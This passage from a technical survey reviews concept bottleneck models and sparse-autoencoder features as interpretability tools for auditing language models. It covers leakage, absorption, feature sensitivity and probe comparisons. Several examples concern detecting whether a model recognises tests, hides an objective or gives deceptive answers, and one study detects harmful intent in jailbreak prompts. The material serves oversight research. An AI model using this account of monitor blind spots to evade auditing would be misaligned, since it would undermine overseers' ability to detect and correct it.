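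A year later, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) examined how leakage affects people who rely on the scores. Its example is an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. But g can give "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher one for dogs, and f can compare the two probabilities to tell the animals apart.

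On the bird photographs, one of their joint models named the species correctly for 82.1% of images but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%. This measure is strict, since one wrong concept makes the whole image a failure, but a bottleneck with yes-or-no scores got every concept right for 68.0% of images, with only slightly lower species accuracy (79.5%). Supplying true concept values erased the extra information that f depended on, so the sequential and joint models' predictions got worse, and the models still made mistakes after receiving every concept.

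### Measuring leakage in bits

These tests detect leakage by comparing accuracies. Parisini and colleagues define it with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty in y is

H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible values of y and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The mutual information I(a; y) is H(y) minus the average uncertainty that remains in y once a is known.

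Write cᵢ for the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ for the model's score. The score leaks about the task when

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

and it leaks about another concept j when

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

Measuring leakage requires comparing the score with the true concept, because leakage is only the information the score carries beyond what the concept itself carries. For example, bone spurs carry information about arthritis, so a score for bone spurs should carry it too.

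Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent fair coins and y = c₁ OR c₂. Then y is 1 with probability 3/4, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If c₁ is 1, y is certain, and if c₁ is 0, y equals c₂, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true value of c₁ carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about y.

Now suppose that a bottleneck lists only c₁, and that training produces these scores:

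| c₁ | c₂ | y | Score for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score always classifies c₁ correctly, so a check of concept accuracy would not detect a problem. But it also encodes c₂ wherever c₂ affects y. The score therefore determines y completely and carries all 0.811 bits of information about it, half a bit more than it should. It also carries half a bit of information about c₂, while the true c₁ carries none.

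If f outputs 1 whenever the score is above 0.15, it is always correct. Suppose a user then replaces each score with the true value of c₁. When c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1, the score drops from 0.2 to 0 and f's output changes from 1 to 0, which is wrong. This happens on a quarter of the inputs, so correct information from the user lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Parisini and colleagues found experimentally that their measures of the two kinds of leakage strongly predict how models behave under such interventions, and the example shows one reason to expect this. The measures are easy to compute in the example because the score takes only three values. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that real representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate these quantities or use proxies.

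Mahinpei and colleagues used one such proxy for leakage between concepts. They trained a joint bottleneck on three independent concepts and measured how often one concept's score was higher for an example with a different concept than for an example without it. If each score carried information only about its own concept, this would happen half the time. The measured rates were between 63% and 67%, even though the bottleneck included every concept that the answer depended on.

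### Causes and attempted remedies

Joint training is the most obvious cause of leakage, especially when λ, the weight on concept accuracy, is small. A missing concept also makes leakage more likely, because g can then improve the answer only by putting the missing information into some other score. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model meets its training objective in a way the designer did not intend.

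But Havasi and colleagues saw leakage on bird photographs and hospital records where the concept lists were complete. They attribute it to g, which in an ordinary bottleneck predicts each concept separately and so cannot represent that fur and scales never occur together. If f receives probabilities, it can learn to compensate for this, but if it receives only yes-or-no values, it can't, and accuracy drops.

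Their remedy keeps the yes-or-no values and improves g by having it predict the concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions. On the birds, this model got all concepts right for 81.4% of images and the species right for 81.7%, within about a point of the leaky joint models. It trains more slowly, taking 173 seconds instead of 27 for one pass through the hospital records' training data. For incomplete concept lists, they add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself and that the user can leave out of a prediction.

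Other researchers have tried to keep probabilities but remove the information they leak. Lockhart and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with different neurons switched off at random, and report that the resulting probabilities leak no information. Another approach removes correlations between the concept representations during training. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this approach and could still predict each concept from the other concepts' representations, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still share information.

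Seemingly minor design choices also affect how much extra information a concept score carries. In an artificial task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true values of three concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. For the same concepts and answers, the scores of a trained g predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy when they could take any value, and with 89.5% when g squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1.

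Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that all this follows from a gap in the training objective. The objective requires each score to contain enough information to recover its concept. It never requires the score to contain nothing else, and in the worst case a representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy it. They therefore add a term that minimises

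I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ)

which is the information that the representation zⱼ contains about the input x once the concept is already known. In the coin example this is half a bit, because an observer who knows that c₁ is 0 can still learn c₂ from whether the score is 0.1 or 0.2. For a yes-or-no concept the new term penalises the squared distance between the representation and a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The closer the scores of all "absent" images come to a single value, the less anyone can read from the differences between them.

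### A defence of some leakage

By 2026 most researchers treated leakage as simply a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that a model limited to one is often too inaccurate to use. On this view, it is better to control where the extra information goes.

The paper divides the representation of each concept into C̄ᵢ, the part that a user changes in an intervention, and Rᵢ, the remainder. It calls leakage benign if two conditions hold:

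- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together contain whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. What the concept adds to the prediction is in the part that the user can change.

A bottleneck for the coin example could meet the first condition by using a pure score for c₁ and a separate, unnamed number for c₂. It would still carry 0.811 bits about the answer, but correcting c₁ would no longer destroy the information about c₂. The bottleneck would not strictly meet the second condition, because c₁ adds 0.5 bits about the answer when c₂ is known but only 0.311 bits on its own.

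To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error in the final answer when every concept score is set to its true value. In the main demonstration, a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts about equally well and benefited more from corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted items, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

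This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil interventions. It also shows how much the model depends on unnamed activations, which account for a gain of almost 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the alternative explains no more and is far less accurate. That argument is persuasive for identifying birds, but someone who suspects a model of hiding an objective may care most about the unnamed part.

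The paper also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, and that leaked information may make it easier for a model to rely on spurious patterns. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the second concern legitimate but attributes it to neural networks in general. This emphasis differs from the view of leakage as shortcut learning.

Near the end, Espinosa Zarlenga briefly discusses SAEs, comparing localisation to monosemanticity, the property of a feature that responds to a single concept, and describing steering with such features as a use of benign leakage. The comparison can be extended to sufficiency. An SAE's reconstruction and its reconstruction error always add up to the original activation, so together they preserve all of its information, which guarantees something like sufficiency. Localisation is not guaranteed, because whether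 the information about a concept is in the feature named after it, and whether that feature contains much else, depends on the dictionary.

### What remains without a final task

An SAE is not trained jointly with the language model, and joint training was the mechanism behind the worst results on the x-rays. The language model also computes its output from the original activations, not from the SAE's feature strengths.

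But the digit experiment had no joint training either, since g was trained without reference to the task. The leak required only that the scores vary for reasons other than the concept and that a later classifier use that variation. The formula for an SAE's feature strengths suggests that they can vary in the same way, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

A feature's strength depends on the dot product between its direction and the activation. If the activation is a sum of contributions from several properties, every property whose direction is not at right angles to the feature's will raise or lower that dot product. If models use superposition, some directions must overlap in this way.

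Suppose a feature has the label "this is a test" and an offset of −1. A test prompt contributes 5 to the dot product. A medical subject contributes 4 units in another direction, which has an overlap of 0.25 with the feature's direction, so it adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the dot product.

| Prompt | Dot product | Strength after the offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Test, medical | 6 | 5 |
| Test, other subject | 5 | 4 |
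| Real use, medical | 1 | 0 |
| Real use, other subject | 0 | 0 |

If half the prompts are tests and, independently, half are medical, whether a prompt is a test carries no information about its subject. The feature's strength carries half a bit about the subject, because it reveals whether each test prompt is medical. The feature therefore leaks by Parisini and colleagues' definition. An auditor who compared strengths might conclude that the model recognises medical tests more clearly than others, when the difference comes only from the overlap. Whether the feature fired is still a perfect and pure indicator of a test.

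SAE training has no counterpart to the term that Almudévar and colleagues add to penalise this overlap, and it may even favour the overlap. If tests in the training text are often medical, a direction for tests that tilts slightly towards medicine can reconstruct more of the activation with one active feature. Feature strengths also have no upper limit, like the unrestricted scores that leaked more information in Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial task.

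SAEs have an important advantage here because ReLU sets everything below the threshold to exactly zero. No image in the digit experiment showed a 4 or a 5, and the classifier got its information from differences between very low scores. A feature that stayed at zero on all of those images would have carried no information.

Most features are zero on most inputs, which also limits how much they can leak on average. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, whether it fires has an uncertainty of about 0.08 bits. If its strength has 16 equally common levels when it fires, the strength adds 4 bits on those inputs, or 0.04 bits averaged over all inputs. But an auditor mostly looks at inputs on which the feature fired, and there the auditor could misread all 4 bits.

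Some of that variation may be part of the concept. A feature that detects tests might fire more strongly on a prompt with more obvious signs of a test, and few auditors would call that hidden information. But if the annotation is only yes or no, the variation would still count as leakage whenever it helped predict something else. To distinguish variation in the concept from hidden information, a researcher has to find out what the feature's strength varies with.

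Since the model doesn't use the feature strengths, the harm comes from people and programs that do. If a developer trains a classifier on feature strengths to predict which answers are deceptive, the SAE corresponds to g and the classifier to f. This is a sequential bottleneck with soft scores, the same arrangement that reached 69% on concepts that were false for every image. If the classifier works well and puts a large weight on a feature called "uncertainty", that shows the strengths contain useful information, but not that uncertainty has anything to do with deception.

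Rocchi and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained SAEs supports this caution. The feature strengths of an untrained SAE predicted the labelled concept scores almost as well as those of a trained one on the bird images, but far worse on ImageNet. The untrained features closely resemble the random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues, because an ordinary SAE feature also fires on one side of a flat boundary.

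Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing soft scores with hard ones as a test, and the same comparison works for a dictionary. The developer can retrain the classifier using only whether each feature fired, not how strongly. A sharp fall in accuracy would mean that the original classifier had relied on how strongly the features fired, which the labels do not describe. Comparison with a second classifier built on random directions would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the particular features in the dictionary.

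### Bottlenecks built from SAE features

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, though its aim was to build a better bottleneck. It trained an SAE on the activations of CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, using a large collection of images without task labels. It then named each feature after the closest word in a vocabulary of 20,000, froze the SAE, and trained a linear classifier for each of four image datasets on the feature strengths. In the terms used above, g learns only to reconstruct, and f learns afterwards.

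The resulting bottlenecks were very accurate. The table compares them with a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's activations and with an earlier design that starts from a list of concepts written by a language model. All three use the same version of CLIP.

| Dataset | Classifier on CLIP's activations | Bottleneck on SAE features | Bottleneck on a written concept list |
|---|---|---|---|
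| ImageNet (objects) | 80.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 55.1% | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 83.1% | 82.1% | 77.4% |

These results are hard to interpret for someone worried about leakage. A bottleneck that almost matches direct access to the activations may have found nearly all the concepts that matter. But Mahinpei and colleagues came close to the accuracy of raw pixels with random concepts, so strong leakage would also produce a near match. Espinosa Zarlenga leans towards the leakage explanation, arguing that bottlenecks built on large pretrained models, including this one, have representations that "encode far more information" than their discovered concepts capture. The paper offers this as an argument for benign leakage but does not measure that leakage for SAE features.

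An experiment on spurious backgrounds is more informative. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds always on water. In the test photographs, the background was unrelated to the type of bird. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck with five concepts for each of the two classes. They then intervened by either keeping only the concepts whose names relate to birds or removing only those concepts.

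| Test photographs | Before | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

The names were accurate enough to use for choosing which concepts to keep or remove. Keeping the bird concepts helped most where the background was misleading, and removing them left a classifier that relied mostly on the background. Sorting the features by name could not have had such a clear effect if information about birds and backgrounds had been thoroughly mixed across them. This is evidence of something close to localisation in an SAE, without any training to produce it.

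However, the background still affected predictions after the concepts named for backgrounds were removed. With only bird concepts left, the classifier recognised 91.4% of water birds on water but 71.3% of water birds on land, a gap of 20 points. For land birds the gap was 10 points. One likely explanation is leakage: the strengths of the bird features varied with the scenery, and the classifier had learned its weights on photographs where scenery predicted the answer perfectly. Another is that CLIP represents a bird less clearly when it appears somewhere unusual, so the right features fire too weakly or not at all. Rao and colleagues do not attribute the gap to either, and the accuracies aren't enough to determine the cause.

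A more controlled version of the experiment could distinguish hidden background information from poor detection. It would paste the same bird onto land and onto water, then compare the strength of each bird feature. If the strengths shift consistently towards the class usually found in that setting, the features carry information about the background, but if they only weaken in unfamiliar settings, the problem is detection. An auditor of a language model can do the same with text by keeping every sign of a test in a prompt and changing only the subject from code to medicine. Any systematic change in the strength of the "this is a test" feature would be an estimate of what it carries besides its label.

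## Whether a feature fires when its label says it should

A feature labeled "this is a test" can fire on a prompt that is not a test, which undermines claims that the concept is present. It can also stay at zero on a prompt that is a test, which undermines claims that the concept is absent. Researchers measure the first error with precision, the share of the feature's firings where the concept is present, and the second with recall, the share of inputs containing the concept where the feature fires. If a feature fires on 100 prompts, 80 of them tests, and misses another 80 tests, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

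A detector can also score well on ordinary data while depending on the wrong part of the input. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, trained concept bottleneck models on the bird photographs and then blacked out parts of each bird. Hiding the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. A model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, because the colour can usually be inferred from the head and body. Such a model is right about most birds but is likely to be wrong about one with an unusual tail.

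Raman and colleagues also prove that if concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can achieve low error on one using only information about the others. Newer designs still have this problem. According to *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), bottlenecks that don't use human concept labels often respond to unrelated regions of the image. Similarly, the label of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature may name a concept when the feature actually responds to something that usually accompanies it.

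### Firing without the concept

Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing how strongly features fire on worked-out solutions and on other text, then keeping those that differ most. But worked-out solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to those words would pass this test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish such features from ones that respond to reasoning itself.

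They ranked features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. They took the top 100 in each of 22 configurations, which covered several models, layers and reasoning datasets. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most, inserted a few into ordinary web text, and measured how much the feature's activation changed.

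Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. This count is generous because it includes small effects (a d of 0.2 or more) and uses each feature's strongest response to several ways of inserting the words. For the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect (a d of at least 0.8). Even the lower figure weakens the case for citing one of these features as a sign of reasoning.

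For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used a language model to search for counterexamples. The language model was given the passages that activated a feature and generated a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. It then wrote texts that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, along with paraphrases of the passages that kept the reasoning. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature reached at least half of its highest strength on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

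Ma and colleagues examined 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "We are given". The standard was strict, since a genuine feature had to ignore reasoning-like wording and still fire however the reasoning was paraphrased. A determined search will also find some failures in almost any detector, so the result doesn't show how common these failures are in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

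Their explanation for the pattern is that a sparsity penalty treats a fixed cue and a varied behaviour differently. They write the activation on a reasoning passage as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. They assume that the dictionary already contains all k directions, at right angles to one another. The best sparse code then follows a simple rule: with a penalty weight of λ, every strength moves towards zero by λ/2, and any strength smaller than that disappears.

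Suppose the cue and the varied part each have a squared length of 1, and λ is 0.4. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. If the varied part occupies 4 directions, its typical size in each is 0.5, and about half of its squared length remains. If it occupies 100 directions, its typical size in each is 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, and only about 1% remains. The dictionary in this example could represent reasoning accurately, but the penalty for doing so would outweigh the gain in reconstruction accuracy.

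Ma and colleagues present this argument as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how real SAEs learn their directions. But the argument isn't specific to reasoning. Tests come in many forms and share a few stock phrases, so a feature labeled "this is a test" might fire mostly on those phrases. The label probably wouldn't reveal this. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, note that labels based on activating passages are often broad summaries of text that happens to occur together. An auditor could check by inserting "choose the correct answer" into an ordinary user's request and seeing whether the feature fires.

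### Silence when the concept is present

Feature absorption, in which a feature fails to fire on some inputs that match its label, arises when one concept implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified it in features for the first letter of a word. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is its child.

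Suppose a model has a direction s for "starts with S" and a direction w for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation for "short" is s + w. The activation for "snake", which has no direction of its own, is s. A dictionary with the entries s and w can rebuild both words exactly. A dictionary with the entries s and (s + w)/√2 can also do this, provided that the "starts with S" feature stays at zero on "short".

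| Word | Dictionary | Strength of "starts with S" | Strength of "short" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| snake | Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| short | Absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the absorbed one has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Unlike merging concepts, as in the earlier "coding test" example, absorption needs no extra dictionary entries, so limiting the dictionary's size does not discourage it.

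The SAE must also keep the parent feature from firing on one particular word. The simplest SAEs use the same direction to compute a feature's strength and to rebuild the activation, but many later designs learn a separate direction for each. The "starts with S" feature can then compute its strength along s − w, which gives 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short", and still rebuild along s.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data containing four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. But when one concept (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

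In Gemma-2-2B, one early-layer feature from a published SAE seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. It fired on the other S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This second feature's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to that direction.

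An intervention confirmed that this contribution mattered. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. But once the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model represented and used the first letter of "short" while the feature named after that letter was at zero. In an audit, that zero would have supported the false claim that the model was not representing the letter.

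Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs that allow fewer active features. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many, so changing the number of active features mostly exchanged one error for the other. The measured rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted only cases in which the main features did not fire at all and a single other feature clearly took over.

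First letters are convenient to study because the right answer is always clear. The experiments don't show how often absorption affects a concept like "this is a test", but it has the structure that absorption requires, because narrower concepts imply it. For example, every prompt from a well-known coding benchmark is a test. If the dictionary has a feature for that benchmark, that feature could absorb the general concept, and the test feature would then not fire on those prompts.

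A strong penalty can also have the opposite effect and silence the children. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when this becomes the cheaper option for a family of concepts such as kinds of fruit. Suppose that k kinds are active at once, and that the penalty is λ for each active feature. Separate features for each kind cost kλ. A single "fruit" feature costs λ, but it leaves an error of α² for each kind, where α is the size of whatever distinguishes that kind from the others. The two costs are equal when

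λ = α²k/(k − 1)

and above that value the single feature is cheaper. With α = 0.5 and five kinds active, the boundary is at about 0.31. An auditor may therefore find a general feature without its special cases, or special cases that have taken over part of the general feature, depending on a setting that someone chose before training.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to the sparsity penalty, which treats each input separately, so nothing in training encourages a feature to behave consistently across inputs. It adds a training term that encourages this consistency, and reports significantly less absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes absorbed cases as systematic "blind spots" and trains the SAE to learn parent and child features as an explicit hierarchy. If such methods also work for the concepts auditors care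 about, absorption is a fault of particular training objectives, and auditors will need to know which objective produced the dictionary they use.

### How often features miss

Absorption is only one reason a feature might fail to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure these failures whatever their cause. They collect 15 passages on which a feature fires and ask a language model to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it also fires.

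The language model is not given the feature's label. In early trials, including a label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because labels were often too general. Sensitivity therefore measures whether a feature activates on text similar to the text that already activates it. A feature can have perfect sensitivity and still fail to activate on much of the text its label describes.

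In a sample from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, the usual standard. Most of these fired on more than half of the new passages that should have activated them, but 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared them with the originals without knowing where each had come from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

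As with absorption, larger dictionaries did worse. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven other types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to work better at large sizes. This is awkward for auditors, who need large dictionaries to cover specific concepts.

These averages may be too favourable for the features that matter most in an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or that stopped firing when the text around the example was shortened. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. A feature that fires when a model recognises an unusual kind of test might well be rare and depend on a long context.

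A typical sensitivity supports an absence claim more strongly if the misses are random. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.86 misses 14% of suitable texts. If each miss were independent, the chance of the feature failing to fire on three suitable test prompts in a row would be 0.14³, or about 0.3%, and an auditor could draw a fairly strong conclusion from three zeros. But absorption makes the misses systematic. A feature that fails to fire on one benchmark prompt because of absorption may fail on all of them, so testing a hundred more prompts from the same benchmark would add almost no evidence.

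### Comparison with linear probes

Auditors who can name the concept they are looking for can train a linear probe, the kind of classifier behind a concept activation vector. If SAE features correspond to the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses a few well-chosen features should outperform an ordinary probe, at least when the training examples are few or misleading.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a front-page headline or a question with a correct answer. For each task, they selected the features whose average strengths differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier on those strengths. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations. In most conditions, they used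 validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on separate test data.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
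| Imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Test prompts in another language or form, on 8 tasks | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

The result for shifted data is the most relevant to an audit, because a model in use will receive prompts unlike the auditor's examples. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single feature with a matching label did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On French translations of the prompts, the AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the feature did not fire at all on the French phrase. A more accurate label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'", but an auditor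 who saw only the English examples would have had no reason to choose it.

Another feature recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it. This partly supports Garriga-Alonso's view that poor labels cause much of the trouble, although better labels would not make the "living room" feature work in French.

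Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results from preliminary experiments at Anthropic in 2024, in which classifiers built on SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary ones at recognising prompts about biological hazards. They used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, whereas the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the whole-prompt method on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes outperformed last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But when they also let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports better results for SAE features on safety-related data but compares them only with single-token probes, so their advantage might also shrink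 against whole-prompt probes.

SAE features had one clear success. A feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the official labels of a grammar dataset, and often the labels turned out to be wrong. A panel of three language models rejected about a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this one feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe or a classifier using 128 features. Both of those had learned from the faulty labels, while the single feature had not, so it couldn't inherit their mistakes. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the labelling problem, so the feature's advantage was in classifying the difficult sentences, not in finding them.

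Kantamneni and colleagues caution that classification is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might offer little advantage over a good probe, so a weak result in this comparison doesn't prove that the features are wrong.

### Detecting harmful intent

Most of the 113 tasks have little to do with safety. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task much closer to an audit, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Two kinds of prompt made this difficult: jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking a model to count the words in it. The researchers trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and harmless variations, then tested them on others and on prompts from different sources.

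A linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected the SAE features to generalize better than the linear probe, because a detector that uses few features should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

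They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that the probes could use everything the dictionary preserved. On unfamiliar prompts, their AUC was 0.048 lower than that of probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. Some of the relevant information was therefore in the reconstruction error, which the features do not capture.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is correct. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model. The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form, or missed some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case using fewer features gives no protection against them. If harmful intent is a loose mixture of concepts, the features might represent the model accurately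 and still not match the category that a safety team has to monitor.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which improved the data for every detector, including the linear probe. An ordinary probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect question marks and then failed on new prompts. The researchers think they could have found these faults by other means, given more time.

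### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

While a linear probe shows how well a detector can do, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a poor dictionary can do by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, they fixed the directions that rebuild the activation. In another, they fixed the directions that determine when each feature fires, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the rebuilding. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the rebuilding directions move, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points.

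The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the usual measures. Their labels scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and their best single feature for a named concept had an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72. The two kinds of SAE were about equal on a test of editing facts.

Calling this version "random" is slightly misleading, because the soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a lot. Each feature had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which let it move by up to about 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, but a feature that moves 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it was previously unrelated to.

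The fully fixed versions are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. They reconstructed the activations much less well, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the original SAE. When the firing directions were random, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. But single-feature detection was nearly as accurate. At one setting, the accuracy was 0.70 for both the original SAE and the version with random rebuilding directions, and 0.65 for the version with random firing directions.

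Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for the feature that best separates tests from other prompts will nearly always find one that does so fairly well, whether or not the trained dictionary captures anything about how the model represents tests.

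The label scores also come from an easy test, in which a language model had to use each label to distinguish 50 passages on which the feature fired from 50 random passages on which it did not. A label such as "reasoning" could score very well even if the feature responded only to "let's break down", since few random passages contain either. The counterexamples of Ma and colleagues are near misses, which make a much harder test. A label can therefore score well even when its feature fails the counterexample test, and the counterexample test is more informative for a presence claim.

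Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A trained dictionary may have learned something real that these measures don't detect. But developers who cite the measures as evidence for a feature need to show that a random dictionary would score lower.

### Finding unknown concepts

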